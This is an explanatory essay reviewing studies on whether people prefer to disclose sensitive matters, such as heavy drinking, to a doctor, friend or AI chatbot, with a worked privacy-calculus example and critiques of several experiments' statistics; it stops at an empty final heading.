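# When People Prefer a Human to an AI for Sensitive Disclosures

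## What people weigh when they choose whom to tell

A sensitive disclosure is telling someone a fact about oneself that could bring shame, blame, punishment or loss if it spread. People make such disclosures to doctors, therapists, priests, lawyers and friends, and many now also make them to chatbots such as ChatGPT. People sometimes tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone they know, but sometimes refuse to tell it what they would tell a person. There are several conflicting explanations for this difference.

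Suppose a woman drinks a bottle of wine most evenings and suspects that she can't stop. She shares custody of her two children with her former husband. She could tell her doctor, but she expects a lecture. This is fear of judgement, the expectation that the listener will think worse of the speaker. She could tell her oldest friend, but the friend is nursing a sick parent, which raises fear of burdening, the expectation that telling a person will worry or tire them. Or she could tell the chatbot she already uses for work emails, but a company runs it, and she has only a vague idea of where her words go.

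In a poll reported in Alcohol Change UK's *UK adults more likely to turn first to a healthcare professional* (2026), 24% of UK adults said they would turn first to a health professional with a concern about their drinking, 17% to a friend, relative or partner, and 6% to an AI platform. These are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would do, and many of the people polled presumably have no drinking problem to hide. Their answers may differ from observed disclosure, which is what people actually reveal, as counted or rated by researchers.

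### Choosing, revealing and feeling heard

Research on this subject often merges the questions of whom a person chooses to tell, how much she then reveals, and whether she feels heard. The answer to one may not predict the others. A drinker might choose her doctor but admit to only half the wine she drinks, or she might tell a chatbot everything and feel afterwards that nobody had listened.

People's intentions are a poor guide to how much they reveal. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, observed what 222 participants disclosed to a chatbot in an online experiment. They concluded that actual sharing follows different mechanisms from the intention to share, and that trusting a chatbot does not necessarily lead people to confide in it.

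The three influence one another. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when they perceived empathy from a chatbot, so feeling heard can lead a person to reveal more. It can also change whom she chooses next time. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), good experiences with AI raise people's preference for it and lower their preference for humans, and people often don't choose to have the first such experience. They ask for information and gradually begin to confide, as the drinker might after asking how many units are in a bottle.

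People have confided in programs since the first chatbots. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that picked a keyword out of a typed sentence and turned the sentence back on the user, like a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum wrote that the user's "sense of being heard and understood" rested on assumptions the user supplied. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that people kept confiding in ELIZA after Weizenbaum had explained that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it, insisted that he leave the room while she used it. She may have wanted no other person to see the conversation. Deception doesn't explain her request, because she knew what the program was.

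### What a person may want from a human

Someone who asks for "a human" may want a listener who understands, one who keeps a confidence, or one who can act and answer for the result. No single listener is best at all three. If a woman has a drinking problem, her friend probably understands her best, but can't treat her and might tell others. Her doctor can arrange supervised withdrawal from alcohol, and she can make a complaint if the doctor handles it badly, but the doctor also keeps records. A chatbot won't gossip with her neighbours, but it can't provide hospital care.

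People disagree about whether a human or an AI is more likely to keep a secret. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, programs designed to act as friends. One said there was "no risk at all" of the companion telling somebody. Another pointed out that a person who spreads a secret loses the friendship. That gives a human a reason to keep quiet that a program doesn't have. Chiu and Foote conclude that users treat what they say as jointly held with the companion, although the companion cannot take on the mutual accountability this involves between people, and the company holds the data.

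A listener's power to act on a disclosure can encourage people to confide or deter them. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% said one reason they used AI was that they feared the steps a professional might trigger. A parent who drinks, for example, may fear losing custody. Health workers in the focus groups of *Advancing Health Equity Through Substance Use Medical Record Data Sharing* described patients who hid substance use because of custody cases, housing or other legal trouble.

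### Theories of why people hold back

The most familiar explanation starts from impression management, people's efforts to control what others think of them. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples, one of adults of all ages and one of people aged 50 and over. In the all-ages sample, 81% had at some time withheld at least one of seven pieces of medically relevant information from a clinician, compared with 61% in the older sample. The most common reason in both samples was not wanting to be judged or lectured, ahead of embarrassment. The seven items covered diet, exercise, medication and disagreement with the clinician's advice, but not alcohol, which would probably cause more shame.

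The fear is sometimes justified. Luderer, Stockreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Stigma from healthcare professionals and care-limiting behaviors in individuals*, questioned 119 inpatients of an addiction unit in Frankfurt, about three-quarters of them dependent on alcohol. Half said that fear of worse treatment had long kept them from telling medical staff about their substance use. Some said that staff were hostile once they knew, or blamed every physical complaint on the addiction. These are patients' own accounts from a single hospital, but the patients were in the drinker's position.

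If people choose whom to tell mainly out of fear of judgement, they should tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor. The difference should be larger for more shameful subjects, and it should disappear if they think a person will read the transcript. Human-like design could also remove the chatbot's advantage. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, treats fear of judgement as a belief about what the listener is thinking, and suggests that people may feel more judged by a program with a human face or an exact memory of earlier conversations. Cox adds that studies of such cues conflict.

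Fear of being a burden, by contrast, should be a bigger obstacle to telling the friend than to telling the doctor, whose job is to listen, and it should grow each time the drinker has to bring the subject up again. Still, in both of Levy and colleagues' samples, patients frequently gave not wanting to take up more of the clinician's time as a reason for withholding information. Among the AI users whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, burden ranked above cost and delay as a reason for turning to AI. Varadarajan and colleagues also cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people who needed help overestimated how much they would inconvenience the helper. Those experiments did not involve mental health crises or unsafe relationships, so they can't show that the drinker is wrong about her friend. But they do suggest a risk in turning to the chatbot every bad evening, since that gives her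 fewer chances to find out how the friend would have responded.

The theory of online disinhibition puts the weight on the medium. Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, gave six reasons why people say things online that they would not say in person:

- They can hide who they are.
- They cannot be seen, and cannot see a frown or a bored look in reply.
- They need not deal with an immediate reaction.
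- They hear the other person's words as a voice in their own head.
- They half-believe that what happens online happens in a make-believe place.
- They see none of the dress and furniture that give a doctor authority.

Suler was writing about people talking to other people, and also noted that some later regret what they revealed. If this account is right, the drinker should open up to a doctor over typed messages almost as readily as to a chatbot, and more readily than to a doctor in person.

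Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, tested whether people are less inhibited with a chatbot by looking for a label effect, the change in response when the same words are said to come from a human or from an AI. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same exchange, which ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. One group read it as a chat with a medical chatbot, another as a chat with a doctor, and a third imagined it face to face with a doctor. People felt no less restrained with the chatbot. Their average willingness to disclose was 4.78 face to face, 4.23 in the chat with the doctor and 3.85 with the chatbot. People were more willing to disclose face to face than in either chat, which is the reverse of what disinhibition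 would produce. The difference between the two chats was small enough to be chance.

I would not lean hard on that last comparison.

People in the typing-doctor group tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine (5.12 on a seven-point scale), so many of them apparently did not believe they were chatting with a doctor. All the participants were imagining the consultation, so the study measures stated preference.

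The "machine heuristic" is a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) tested it with 160 people who booked a flight through a chat agent, which then asked for their credit card details. They were more willing to give the number to a machine agent than to a human one. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* adds that the kind of agent made no difference to people who did not hold this belief. The theory therefore predicts that some people will prefer a chatbot for secrets that someone might steal or pass on. The result may not apply to disclosures about drinking, because a card number is not something to be ashamed of.

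Despite these reasons to prefer a program, people may prefer a human because they think AI lacks care and accountability. Alsaad and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their result. People may accept that a chatbot is competent but still hold back because it has no responsibility towards them and its sympathy seems simulated. If so, they will want a human most when the stakes are high and somebody has to act. The drinker might rehearse her story with a chatbot, but she would want a person to decide whether she can safely stop drinking at home.

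### The privacy calculus

The privacy calculus treats disclosure as a trade: people give up some privacy when they think the outcome is worth the risk. *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* tested a version of it on 369 respondents, in the setting of online purchases. For a sensitive disclosure, a simple form of the sum is:

**value of telling = benefit − (chance of judgement × cost of judgement) − (chance of a leak × cost of a leak)**

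The table shows this calculation for the drinker. All the numbers are invented, and the points only have meaning relative to each other. Telling nobody scores zero.

| Listener | Benefit | Judgement | Leak | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 60 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 30 |
| Friend | 45 | 0.25 × 80 = 20 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 5 |
| Chatbot | 30 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 19 |

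She would benefit most from telling the doctor, who can treat her. The friend's bad opinion would hurt her most. A leak would do her the same harm whoever caused it, because her former husband would learn the same fact. Given these numbers, she tells the doctor.

Changing a single number in the table can change whom the drinker tells. If the doctor lectured her last year, she might put the chance of judgement at 0.9 instead of 0.5. The doctor's value then falls to 10, and she chooses the chatbot, which has a value of 19. If the only change is that the friend turns out to have given up drinking herself, the benefit of telling the friend rises from 45 to 75. The friend's value becomes 35, which is higher than the doctor's. If the only change is that a coming custody hearing raises the harm from a leak from 100 to 1,000, the doctor's value drops to −15, the chatbot's to −71 and the friend's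 to −175, so the drinker tells nobody.

Most of the theories concern one of these numbers. Fear of judgement affects the judgement term, the machine heuristic mainly lowers people's estimate of the chance that a machine will leak what they tell it, and a machine's lack of care and accountability reduces the benefit of telling it. Fear of burdening needs a new term in the sum. If the drinker subtracts 10 points for the worry she would cause the friend who gave up drinking, that friend's score falls from 35 to 25, and the doctor again scores higher than the friend.

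The numbers are also the drinker's beliefs, and some may be wrong. S. Shyam Sundar, who led the flight-booking study, warned in Penn State's account that the people who run a machine can exploit users' trust in it. To reduce the risk that a leak could be traced to them, Chiu and Foote's interviewees used false names with their companions and withheld photographs and identity numbers. The drinker could do the same with a chatbot, but hardly with her own doctor. Yet several interviewees worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would hold too much information about them.

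It is doubtful how much people really weigh risks against benefits before they disclose something. Zhang and Zhu found that privacy concerns reduced what participants disclosed, as the privacy calculus predicts, but that this effect weakened when the information was highly sensitive. The calculus would predict the opposite, because a leak of sensitive information should do more harm. One possible reason is that people with something serious to tell also have more need to tell it, so they benefit more from disclosing it. Another is that they never weigh the decision, and say it without planning to during a conversation about something else.

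## Experiments on how much people reveal to a machine and to a person

If fear of judgement keeps people quiet, they should reveal more when nobody is there to judge them. Survey researchers had reason to test this decades before today's chatbots, because survey results are less accurate when people hide their drug use from an interviewer.

### Forms, envelopes and computers

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reviews the older research. People admitted to more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on a form they filled in alone than in an interview. In 1996 Weisband and Kiesler pooled studies that compared computer questionnaires with older methods. They found that people disclosed more to the computer, and that the difference was largest for things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They attributed this to an illusion of privacy,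 including "the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer".

These studies treat a higher reported figure as a sign of a more honest answer. That is reasonable for heavy drinking, which few people would invent, but it is still an inference unless someone checks the answers against another record.

The computer itself may have contributed little, since a paper form also removes the interviewer. In 1992 Turner and colleagues described a method in which an interviewer asked the question in person, but the respondent wrote the answer on a separate sheet and sealed it in an envelope. People answered more honestly this way, although they knew somebody would read the sheet later.

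Gratch and colleagues therefore distinguish between the presence of another person and the belief that a person is taking in the answers at that moment. The usual ways of asking combine the two differently:

| Way of asking | Is a person in the room? | Does a person take in each answer as it comes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes |
| Answers sealed in an envelope | Yes | No |
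| Interview over a computer link | No | Yes |
| Form or computer questionnaire | No | No |

Patients tell doctors more when they have some rapport with them. A form offers privacy but no rapport, and the lack of rapport may cancel part of what privacy adds to disclosure. Gratch and colleagues wanted to know whether an animated interviewer could offer both.

### A virtual interviewer with and without a person behind it

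Their interviewer, SimSensei, was an animated figure on a screen that spoke, nodded and offered sympathy. It began with small talk, moved on to symptoms like poor sleep, and finished with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of. The researchers recruited 239 people through the classified-ads site Craigslist. They told some that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it like a puppet and could see and hear them.

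In each group, regardless of what participants believed, a hidden operator controlled the interviewer for some of them and software controlled it for the rest. This separates the effect of participants' beliefs from the effect of the software's skill.

People's fear of being judged depended on whether they believed a computer or a person was in control, not on which actually was. Those who believed they were talking to a computer scored 16.54 on a scale of this fear, against 18.61 for those who believed a person was in control. They also made less effort to look good, scoring 56.29 against 59.76 on a measure of impression management. The automated version made more mistakes and people found it less usable, but they were no more afraid of being judged when using it.

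Gratch and colleagues report the effect on fear as d = 0.75, meaning that the two averages differed by three-quarters of a standard deviation. That looks too high, because their test result, F(1, 130) = 4.90, implies a d of about 2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130), or 0.39, for groups of similar size. The averages and standard errors they print imply the same value. The effect on impression management was also modest, at 0.37, and only just reached statistical significance.

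The researchers also analysed only 154 of the 239 people. They dropped 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, and 9 in which the software failed. By subtraction, they must have excluded at least 55 more people for giving the wrong answer when asked who controlled the interviewer. People who doubt what an experimenter tells them may also be warier about disclosing, so removing them after random assignment could have made the two groups differ in more than the label.

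All these scores come from questionnaires that people filled in after the interview. Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency published a journal article in the same year, apparently on the same experiment, that also examined how much people disclosed during the interview. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an outside observer rated how openly people answered the sensitive questions, and the researchers analysed participants' facial expressions. People were more open when they thought they were alone with the computer. Lucas told the University of Southern California, where the team worked, that people will admit things anonymously that they won't admit in person.

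The human in this experiment, though, was a poor substitute for a doctor. She was a stranger who watched unseen through a camera and could reply only with recorded lines. One participant complained, "I don't even know these people." The experiment is good evidence that a hidden observer makes people more guarded, but it can't show that the woman who drinks a bottle of wine most evenings would tell a chatbot more than she would tell a doctor she has known for years.

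Some people may gain more than others from talking to a machine. Kang and Gratch, in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, compared interviews with animated figures to interviews with real people on video. Socially anxious people could disclose more to the animated figures, which fits the idea that fear of judgement holds them back. An average over a whole sample could hide this effect, because confident people have less to gain.

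The advantage may also fade. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients who talked repeatedly to a virtual human gave more self-flattering answers over time, while those who used a text-based system became more candid. Perhaps people start wanting to impress a virtual human whose face they see every week.

### Experiments that found no difference

In an experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), everyone typed to a human, but the researchers told some participants that it was a chatbot. They also randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings or facts, according to *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho's own account of the study in Public Health Post. According to the summary in *Replika in the Metaverse*, the 98 participants got as many emotional and psychological benefits from a supposed chatbot as from a person. Those who talked about their feelings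 benefited more than those who talked about facts.

This is weaker evidence about openness than it may seem. Ho and colleagues were studying how disclosure affects people afterwards, and they told participants what kind of thing to disclose. The sample was also small. If half of the 98 participants saw each label, the study had roughly an even chance of missing a true difference of 0.39 standard deviations, the size found in the fear scores above.

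*Digital Confessions* comes closer to the question and had 286 participants, enough to make a difference of that size hard to miss. Each participant was paired with either a human or a chatbot, whose empathy was either high or low. People rated their disclosures as equally intimate with both kinds of partner, but these ratings don't show how much they held back. Someone who has never told anyone about her drinking will find it very intimate to admit to half of it, even though she has left out the other half.

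### Studies in which people held back from AI

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults each had two typed conversations in random order. One partner was introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam, but both were the same chatbot following the same script. In contrast to what Gratch and colleagues had found, people wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting.

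Most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction alone changed how people responded, even if they didn't believe it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that a partner's label had a similar effect on how close people felt to that partner.

The number of words is a crude measure of disclosure, because someone can write at length about her job without revealing anything private. The questions covered health, work, social life and goals, which the researchers chose as neutral subjects. The answers to Chatbot D12 were shorter but contained stronger emotion, both positive and negative, and by that measure people were more open with the chatbot. The study had only 22 participants, so neither result is strong evidence until someone repeats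 it on subjects that people hide.

Much larger studies asked people to imagine a consultation. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, surveyed 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each read twelve descriptions of a health centre visit in which the patient saw a doctor, a doctor who used an AI system, or a chatbot alone for a problem in cardiology, orthopaedics, dermatology or psychiatry. After each one, they rated statements such as having "a strong intention to disclose health information" to that doctor or chatbot. They were most willing to disclose to the doctor alone and least willing to disclose to the chatbot.

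Riedl and colleagues write that the partner explained more than 33% of the variance in disclosure. The statistic behind this is partial eta squared:

**partial η² = variation due to partner ÷ (variation due to partner + unexplained variation)**

Because everyone rated every partner, partial eta squared can leave out differences in how open people are in general. In an invented example, the partner accounts for 10 units of variation, lasting differences between people for 50, and unexplained variation for 20. Partial eta squared is then 10 ÷ 30, or 33%, although the partner accounts for only 10 of the 80 total units, or 12.5%. The finding is still strong, but it doesn't mean that a third of the differences in how much people would reveal depend on whether the listener is human.

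The design probably also enlarged the effect. Participants read about a doctor, a doctor with AI and a chatbot in the same half-hour, so they could see that the researchers wanted a comparison. They may also have answered all the questions about a scenario from one overall impression of it. In a statistical model, trust, distrust and worry about privacy together explained 99% of the variance in disclosure, more than separate attitudes could plausibly explain. In the same model, distrust predicted *more* disclosure once trust was taken into account. Results like these often appear when several questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

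Alsaad and colleagues avoided a side-by-side comparison by showing each participant only one version of an imagined mental health consultation. The partner explained 5% of the variance in willingness to disclose. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 33%, because when each person sees only one partner, the total variance also includes lasting differences between people.

According to the paper's abstract, people were significantly less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. The tests support this only for a human in the same room, where the gap was 0.93 points. The gap between the doctor by chat and the chatbot was 0.37 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 points in the chatbot's favour to 0.83 in the doctor's. The study is therefore compatible with either no label effect or quite a large one.

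More than half of the 0.93-point gap, 0.55 points, had already appeared when the doctor moved from the room to the screen. That part may not be due to typing alone, because many people apparently took the typing doctor for software. The typing-doctor group's belief that they had faced a machine was much closer to that of the chatbot group (5.92 out of 7) than to that of the face-to-face group (3.10). The study may therefore have been partly comparing a chatbot with a doctor whom people mistook for one, which would make a true label effect look smaller than it is. The question about this belief was also ambiguous, since someone could agree that they had chatted with a "machine-based agent" simply because the chat took place on a phone.

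Most participants presumably never see or hear things that others don't, so they had no such experiences to disclose and were guessing how an imaginary patient would feel.

Alsaad and colleagues attribute the chatbot's low score to a lack of trust, but this is a guess, because they measured only willingness to disclose and how uninhibited people felt. Their discussion refers to a mediation analysis, which would test whether trust explained the result, but they don't report one in their results. They still recommend that services use chatbots for intake (the first questions that decide what help a person needs) and transfer hesitant patients to a human.

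### Whether a more shameful subject changes the choice

Fear of judgement should matter most for the subjects people are most ashamed of. In the older surveys, computers did have their largest advantage on those subjects, but results from the imagined consultations mostly don't fit this pattern. Riedl and colleagues found that people were less willing to disclose in psychiatry than in the other fields in nearly every comparison, whoever they imagined talking to. The drop was largest for the doctor who used AI, and stigma did not make the chatbot relatively more attractive.

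Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, tested whether the sensitivity of a health condition affects people's willingness to use an AI chatbot and disclose information to it. The 1,388 participants, a representative sample of Dutch adults, each read two scenarios about using a chatbot, one for a less sensitive condition and one for a more sensitive one. Half read about physical conditions, such as anaemia, and half about psychological ones, such as an eating disorder. Sensitivity had no significant effect on willingness to disclose, which averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale. It slightly reduced intention to use the chatbot, from 2.83 to 2.75.

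The study by Beets and colleagues had no human comparison, so it can't show whether shame moves people from doctors to chatbots. As the drinker's shame grows, she might become less willing to tell her doctor but stay equally willing to tell a chatbot. Her preference for the chatbot over the doctor would then grow, but the study would detect no change because it measured only her willingness to tell the chatbot.

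Their scenarios also removed much of the reason for secrecy. In the published examples, the patient had recently seen a doctor or psychologist about the condition and then turned to the chatbot with remaining questions or for a summary of a letter. The drinker's difficulty comes earlier, before anyone knows about the drinking.

People's beliefs about the chatbot predicted their willingness to disclose far more strongly than the topic did. Perceived benefits were more than twice as strong a predictor as perceived risks (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and −0.18). As the privacy calculus predicts, people who saw more benefits were more willing to disclose, and those who saw more risks were less willing. But people rated all three in the same questionnaire, so the study can't show which caused which.

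In *Tapping into Key Drivers*, 216 participants imagined giving ChatGPT information about their physical and mental health, and were less likely to do so when the scenario called for more sensitive disclosure. This seems to contradict Beets and colleagues, but the two studies varied different things. Beets and colleagues changed the illness and kept the same questions about sharing personal information, such as medical data, while *Tapping into Key Drivers* changed how much the person had to reveal. Someone might be as willing to name an eating disorder as anaemia, but still refuse to describe what she does after meals.

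The University of Otago (2021) reported a study of whether almost 350 people preferred to discuss 41 topics with a human or an avatar, an animated character. Most people preferred to tell a human about most topics, but their preference for an avatar grew as the topic became more embarrassing. The most embarrassing topics included crime, erectile dysfunction and "smelly private parts". For depression and anxiety, people had almost no preference.

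These are stated preferences too, but they suggest that embarrassment may lead people to prefer a machine, while seriousness may lead them to prefer a doctor. A bad smell is mortifying but rarely dangerous, so a patient may want to ask something that won't show disgust. Hearing voices is frightening as well as shameful, which might be a reason to want a doctor. A drinking problem is also both embarrassing and serious. None of these studies varied embarrassment while holding seriousness constant, so this remains a conjecture.

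### Why the results conflict

The results differ most clearly between imagined and real conversations. People asked to imagine telling a doctor or a machine favored the doctor on average. In real conversations, the results were mixed. People were more open with a supposed computer in the virtual interviewer experiments, equally open with a machine and a person in *Digital Confessions*, and wrote less to Chatbot D12 than to a person.

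A person answering a questionnaire about an imagined disclosure can draw on her opinion of AI without feeling the embarrassment of a real one. That would explain why such studies miss the machine's main advantage. Riedl and colleagues defend their method with evidence that people decide in written scenarios much as they do in real ones, but that evidence concerns decision-making in general and may not apply to shame. Zhang and Zhu give another reason for doubt, having found that actual disclosure to a chatbot follows different mechanisms from the intention to disclose. An experiment that put the same question to some people in a scenario and to others in a real conversation would settle the matter, but none of those described here did that.

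The kind of human may explain part of the difference. The use of real conversation can't fully explain it, because the experiment with Sam also used one and still favoured the human label. Gratch and colleagues offered a stranger who watched through a camera and could not answer freely. Sam was a named research assistant who seemed to be taking part in the conversation. The studies with imagined scenarios offered a doctor, who had training and a duty to help. People may reveal more to a machine than to an onlooker, but more still to a human who has a reason to listen. If so, the results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared the machine with different kinds of human.

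The stakes also differed. Participants recruited through Craigslist were not going to be treated based on what they told SimSensei, whereas the listener in the imagined consultations was supposed to find out what was wrong. A patient who wants a diagnosis has a reason to tell the doctor even unpleasant facts, and a reason to doubt that a chatbot will use them well. This explanation fits the pattern across studies, but the studies differed in so many other ways that the stakes may have had no effect.

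Anonymity could matter more than either. Gratch and colleagues promised both groups anonymity, whereas a doctor knows the patient's name. Joinson found in 2001 that people who talked through computers in separate rooms felt more anonymous and disclosed more than people who talked face to face. Alsaad and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced a face-to-face doctor with one on chat. However, the doctor on chat had a name and a profile picture and was conducting a medical consultation, so a patient would have had little anonymity.

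The evidence is less clear on how much people care about who reads the record later. The sealed envelopes suggest that people can be frank if nobody reacts at the time, even when they expect someone to read the answer eventually. But a survey answer rarely harms the person who gave it, whereas the drinker's medical record might come up in a custody case. Riedl and colleagues' participants worried most about privacy with the chatbot, and those who worried more intended to disclose less.

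Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel's *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger at every session with one that remembered earlier sessions. People felt more comfortable with the chatbot that acted as a stranger when the emotional conversation came first. One of its users, whom Cox quotes elsewhere, compared it to "journaling with helpful prompts". The study concerned how people felt about disclosing, so they may not have revealed more. It also dealt with what the chatbot appeared to remember, which may differ from what the company behind it keeps.

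What people tell a chatbot can become public. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) examined the private information in 102,627 conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, collected in August 2025. Users had created links to share the conversations. Search engines had then indexed the pages, and public web archives had preserved them. Some users probably meant only one friend to see them.

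The studies' dates don't support the explanation that their results conflict because people open up more as chatbots improve. The oldest experiment here with a talking machine is among the most favourable to machines, and Alsaad and colleagues' 2026 study is among the least. The recent studies also didn't necessarily test recent systems. Alsaad and colleagues showed a fixed transcript, Chatbot D12 followed a script, and Beets and colleagues asked people to imagine a chatbot. Riedl and colleagues gathered their answers in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year, so few of their participants can have had a long conversation with a capable language model.

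Experience with chatbots may affect people's willingness to disclose more than the system itself does. Beets and colleagues found that people who had never used an AI chatbot were less willing to disclose to one than people who had. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of the reluctance in studies where people imagined disclosing, and that reluctance could shrink as more people use chatbots. Another possible explanation is that people who dislike the idea of confiding in software never try a chatbot.

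Skill in conversation might not reduce fear of judgement. In the SimSensei experiment, participants found the human-operated version more usable, but were no less afraid of it than of the clumsier software. More human-like design has had mixed effects. Cox describes an experiment by Pickard and Roster in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a face than to an animated figure or a human interviewer. But *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023) summarises an experiment with 178 people in which a human-like picture increased both the range and the depth of what they told a chatbot. This may be because a picture beside a text box only makes a program seem friendly, while a moving face that asks questions aloud also makes the user feel watched.

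*Chatbot Confessions* examines what people actually disclosed to current language models, on a larger scale than a laboratory study could, but it has no comparison with disclosure to humans. It also covers only conversations that users chose to share, which probably leaves out much of what they were most anxious to hide. A direct test would randomly assign people with a real secret, such as how much they drink, to a current chatbot or a clinician. Researchers would then compare what each person said with evidence the person could not alter, such as a blood test for alcohol.

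## Experiments on whom people choose and who makes them feel heard

Outside an experiment, someone who wants to talk about her drinking chooses her own listener, usually knowing whether it is a person or a program. Afterwards, she may or may not feel heard. Researchers use different designs to study the choice and the feeling of being heard.

Label experiments, like the one with Sam and Chatbot D12, change only what people are told about who is replying. In a choice experiment, people pick a human or an AI before they read anything, then get a reply from the one they picked. Their choice shows whom they want to hear from, but their ratings of the reply mix the effect of the words with the effect of knowing who wrote them.

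### What an AI label takes away

*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) is an early account of the label effect. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants wrote about a complex situation in their lives and received a reply from either a human or an AI. Yin and colleagues varied the label separately from the true author. The AI's replies scored better on every measure, including how heard and understood people felt, but people rated a reply lower if they thought an AI had written it.

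Rubin and colleagues examined this penalty across nine studies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, all 6,282 participants saw replies written by an AI. Those who believed a human had written them felt more comforted, validated, happy and understood, and less disturbed, angry, distressed or annoyed.

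In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. Those who believed a human had replied gave empathy ratings 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who believed an AI had. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who believed a human had replied would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if this belief had no effect.

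Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a newer model and 272 participants and found an effect of 0.47. Given the margin of error, the effect could be between roughly 0.23 and 0.71, so the result confirms the penalty but doesn't show that it has grown.

The penalty depends on what the reply offers. Rubin and colleagues distinguished three kinds of empathy, and had the AI write replies that stressed one of them:

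- Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels.
- Affective empathy is sharing the feeling.
- Motivational empathy is concern for the person and a wish to help.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that people rated cognitive replies almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI, but rated affective and motivational replies lower when they were labeled as AI. One likely reason is that readers can check understanding against the text. If the drinker reads that she sounds more frightened of the custody hearing than of the drinking, she knows whether that is right, whoever wrote it. But "I know how that feels" is a claim about the author, and she has good reason to disbelieve it when the author is a program.

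Rubin and colleagues found that people rated a supposedly human reply lower when they thought an AI had helped to write it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found the same when they explicitly labeled the source of the advice. Advice labeled as coming from a human working with an AI seemed no more empathic than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone, and both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below "human" advice.

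### Weak and missing label effects

Labelling advice as AI-written does not always lower its ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) report two experiments at Tilburg University that used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by humans and half by GPT-4. The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, and each participant rated five. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to ratings of the advice's overall quality or of any of the three kinds of empathy. Participants rated GPT-4's advice higher than the human advice on every measure except emotional (affective) empathy, where the two were about equal.

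One reason may be that many people didn't notice the label. Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of the 931 participants, who could not recall what the instructions had told them about the author. In the second experiment, with 500 people, every page repeated the label beside a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21, but had no significant effect on the other two kinds of empathy.

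Even the first experiment isn't strong evidence that the penalty is absent. Festor and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold than usual, and the average rating was slightly higher under the human label in all eight comparisons (four ratings for each true author).

The Tilburg participants were also onlookers, reading advice meant for somebody else. So were the 556 participants in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). They preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis responders and, in other experiments, preferred AI replies even when they knew who had written each one. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* finds a strong preference for human advice among people who must decide whether to follow it, as distinct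 from bystanders who only evaluate it. An onlooker can judge a reply just as a piece of writing, while the person in trouble also cares whether anybody was thinking about her when it was written.

Festor and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people have become used to friendly AI text and no longer rate it lower. Zhao's replication in late 2025 counts against this, at least for people who receive a reply about their own lives.

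### Choosing before reading

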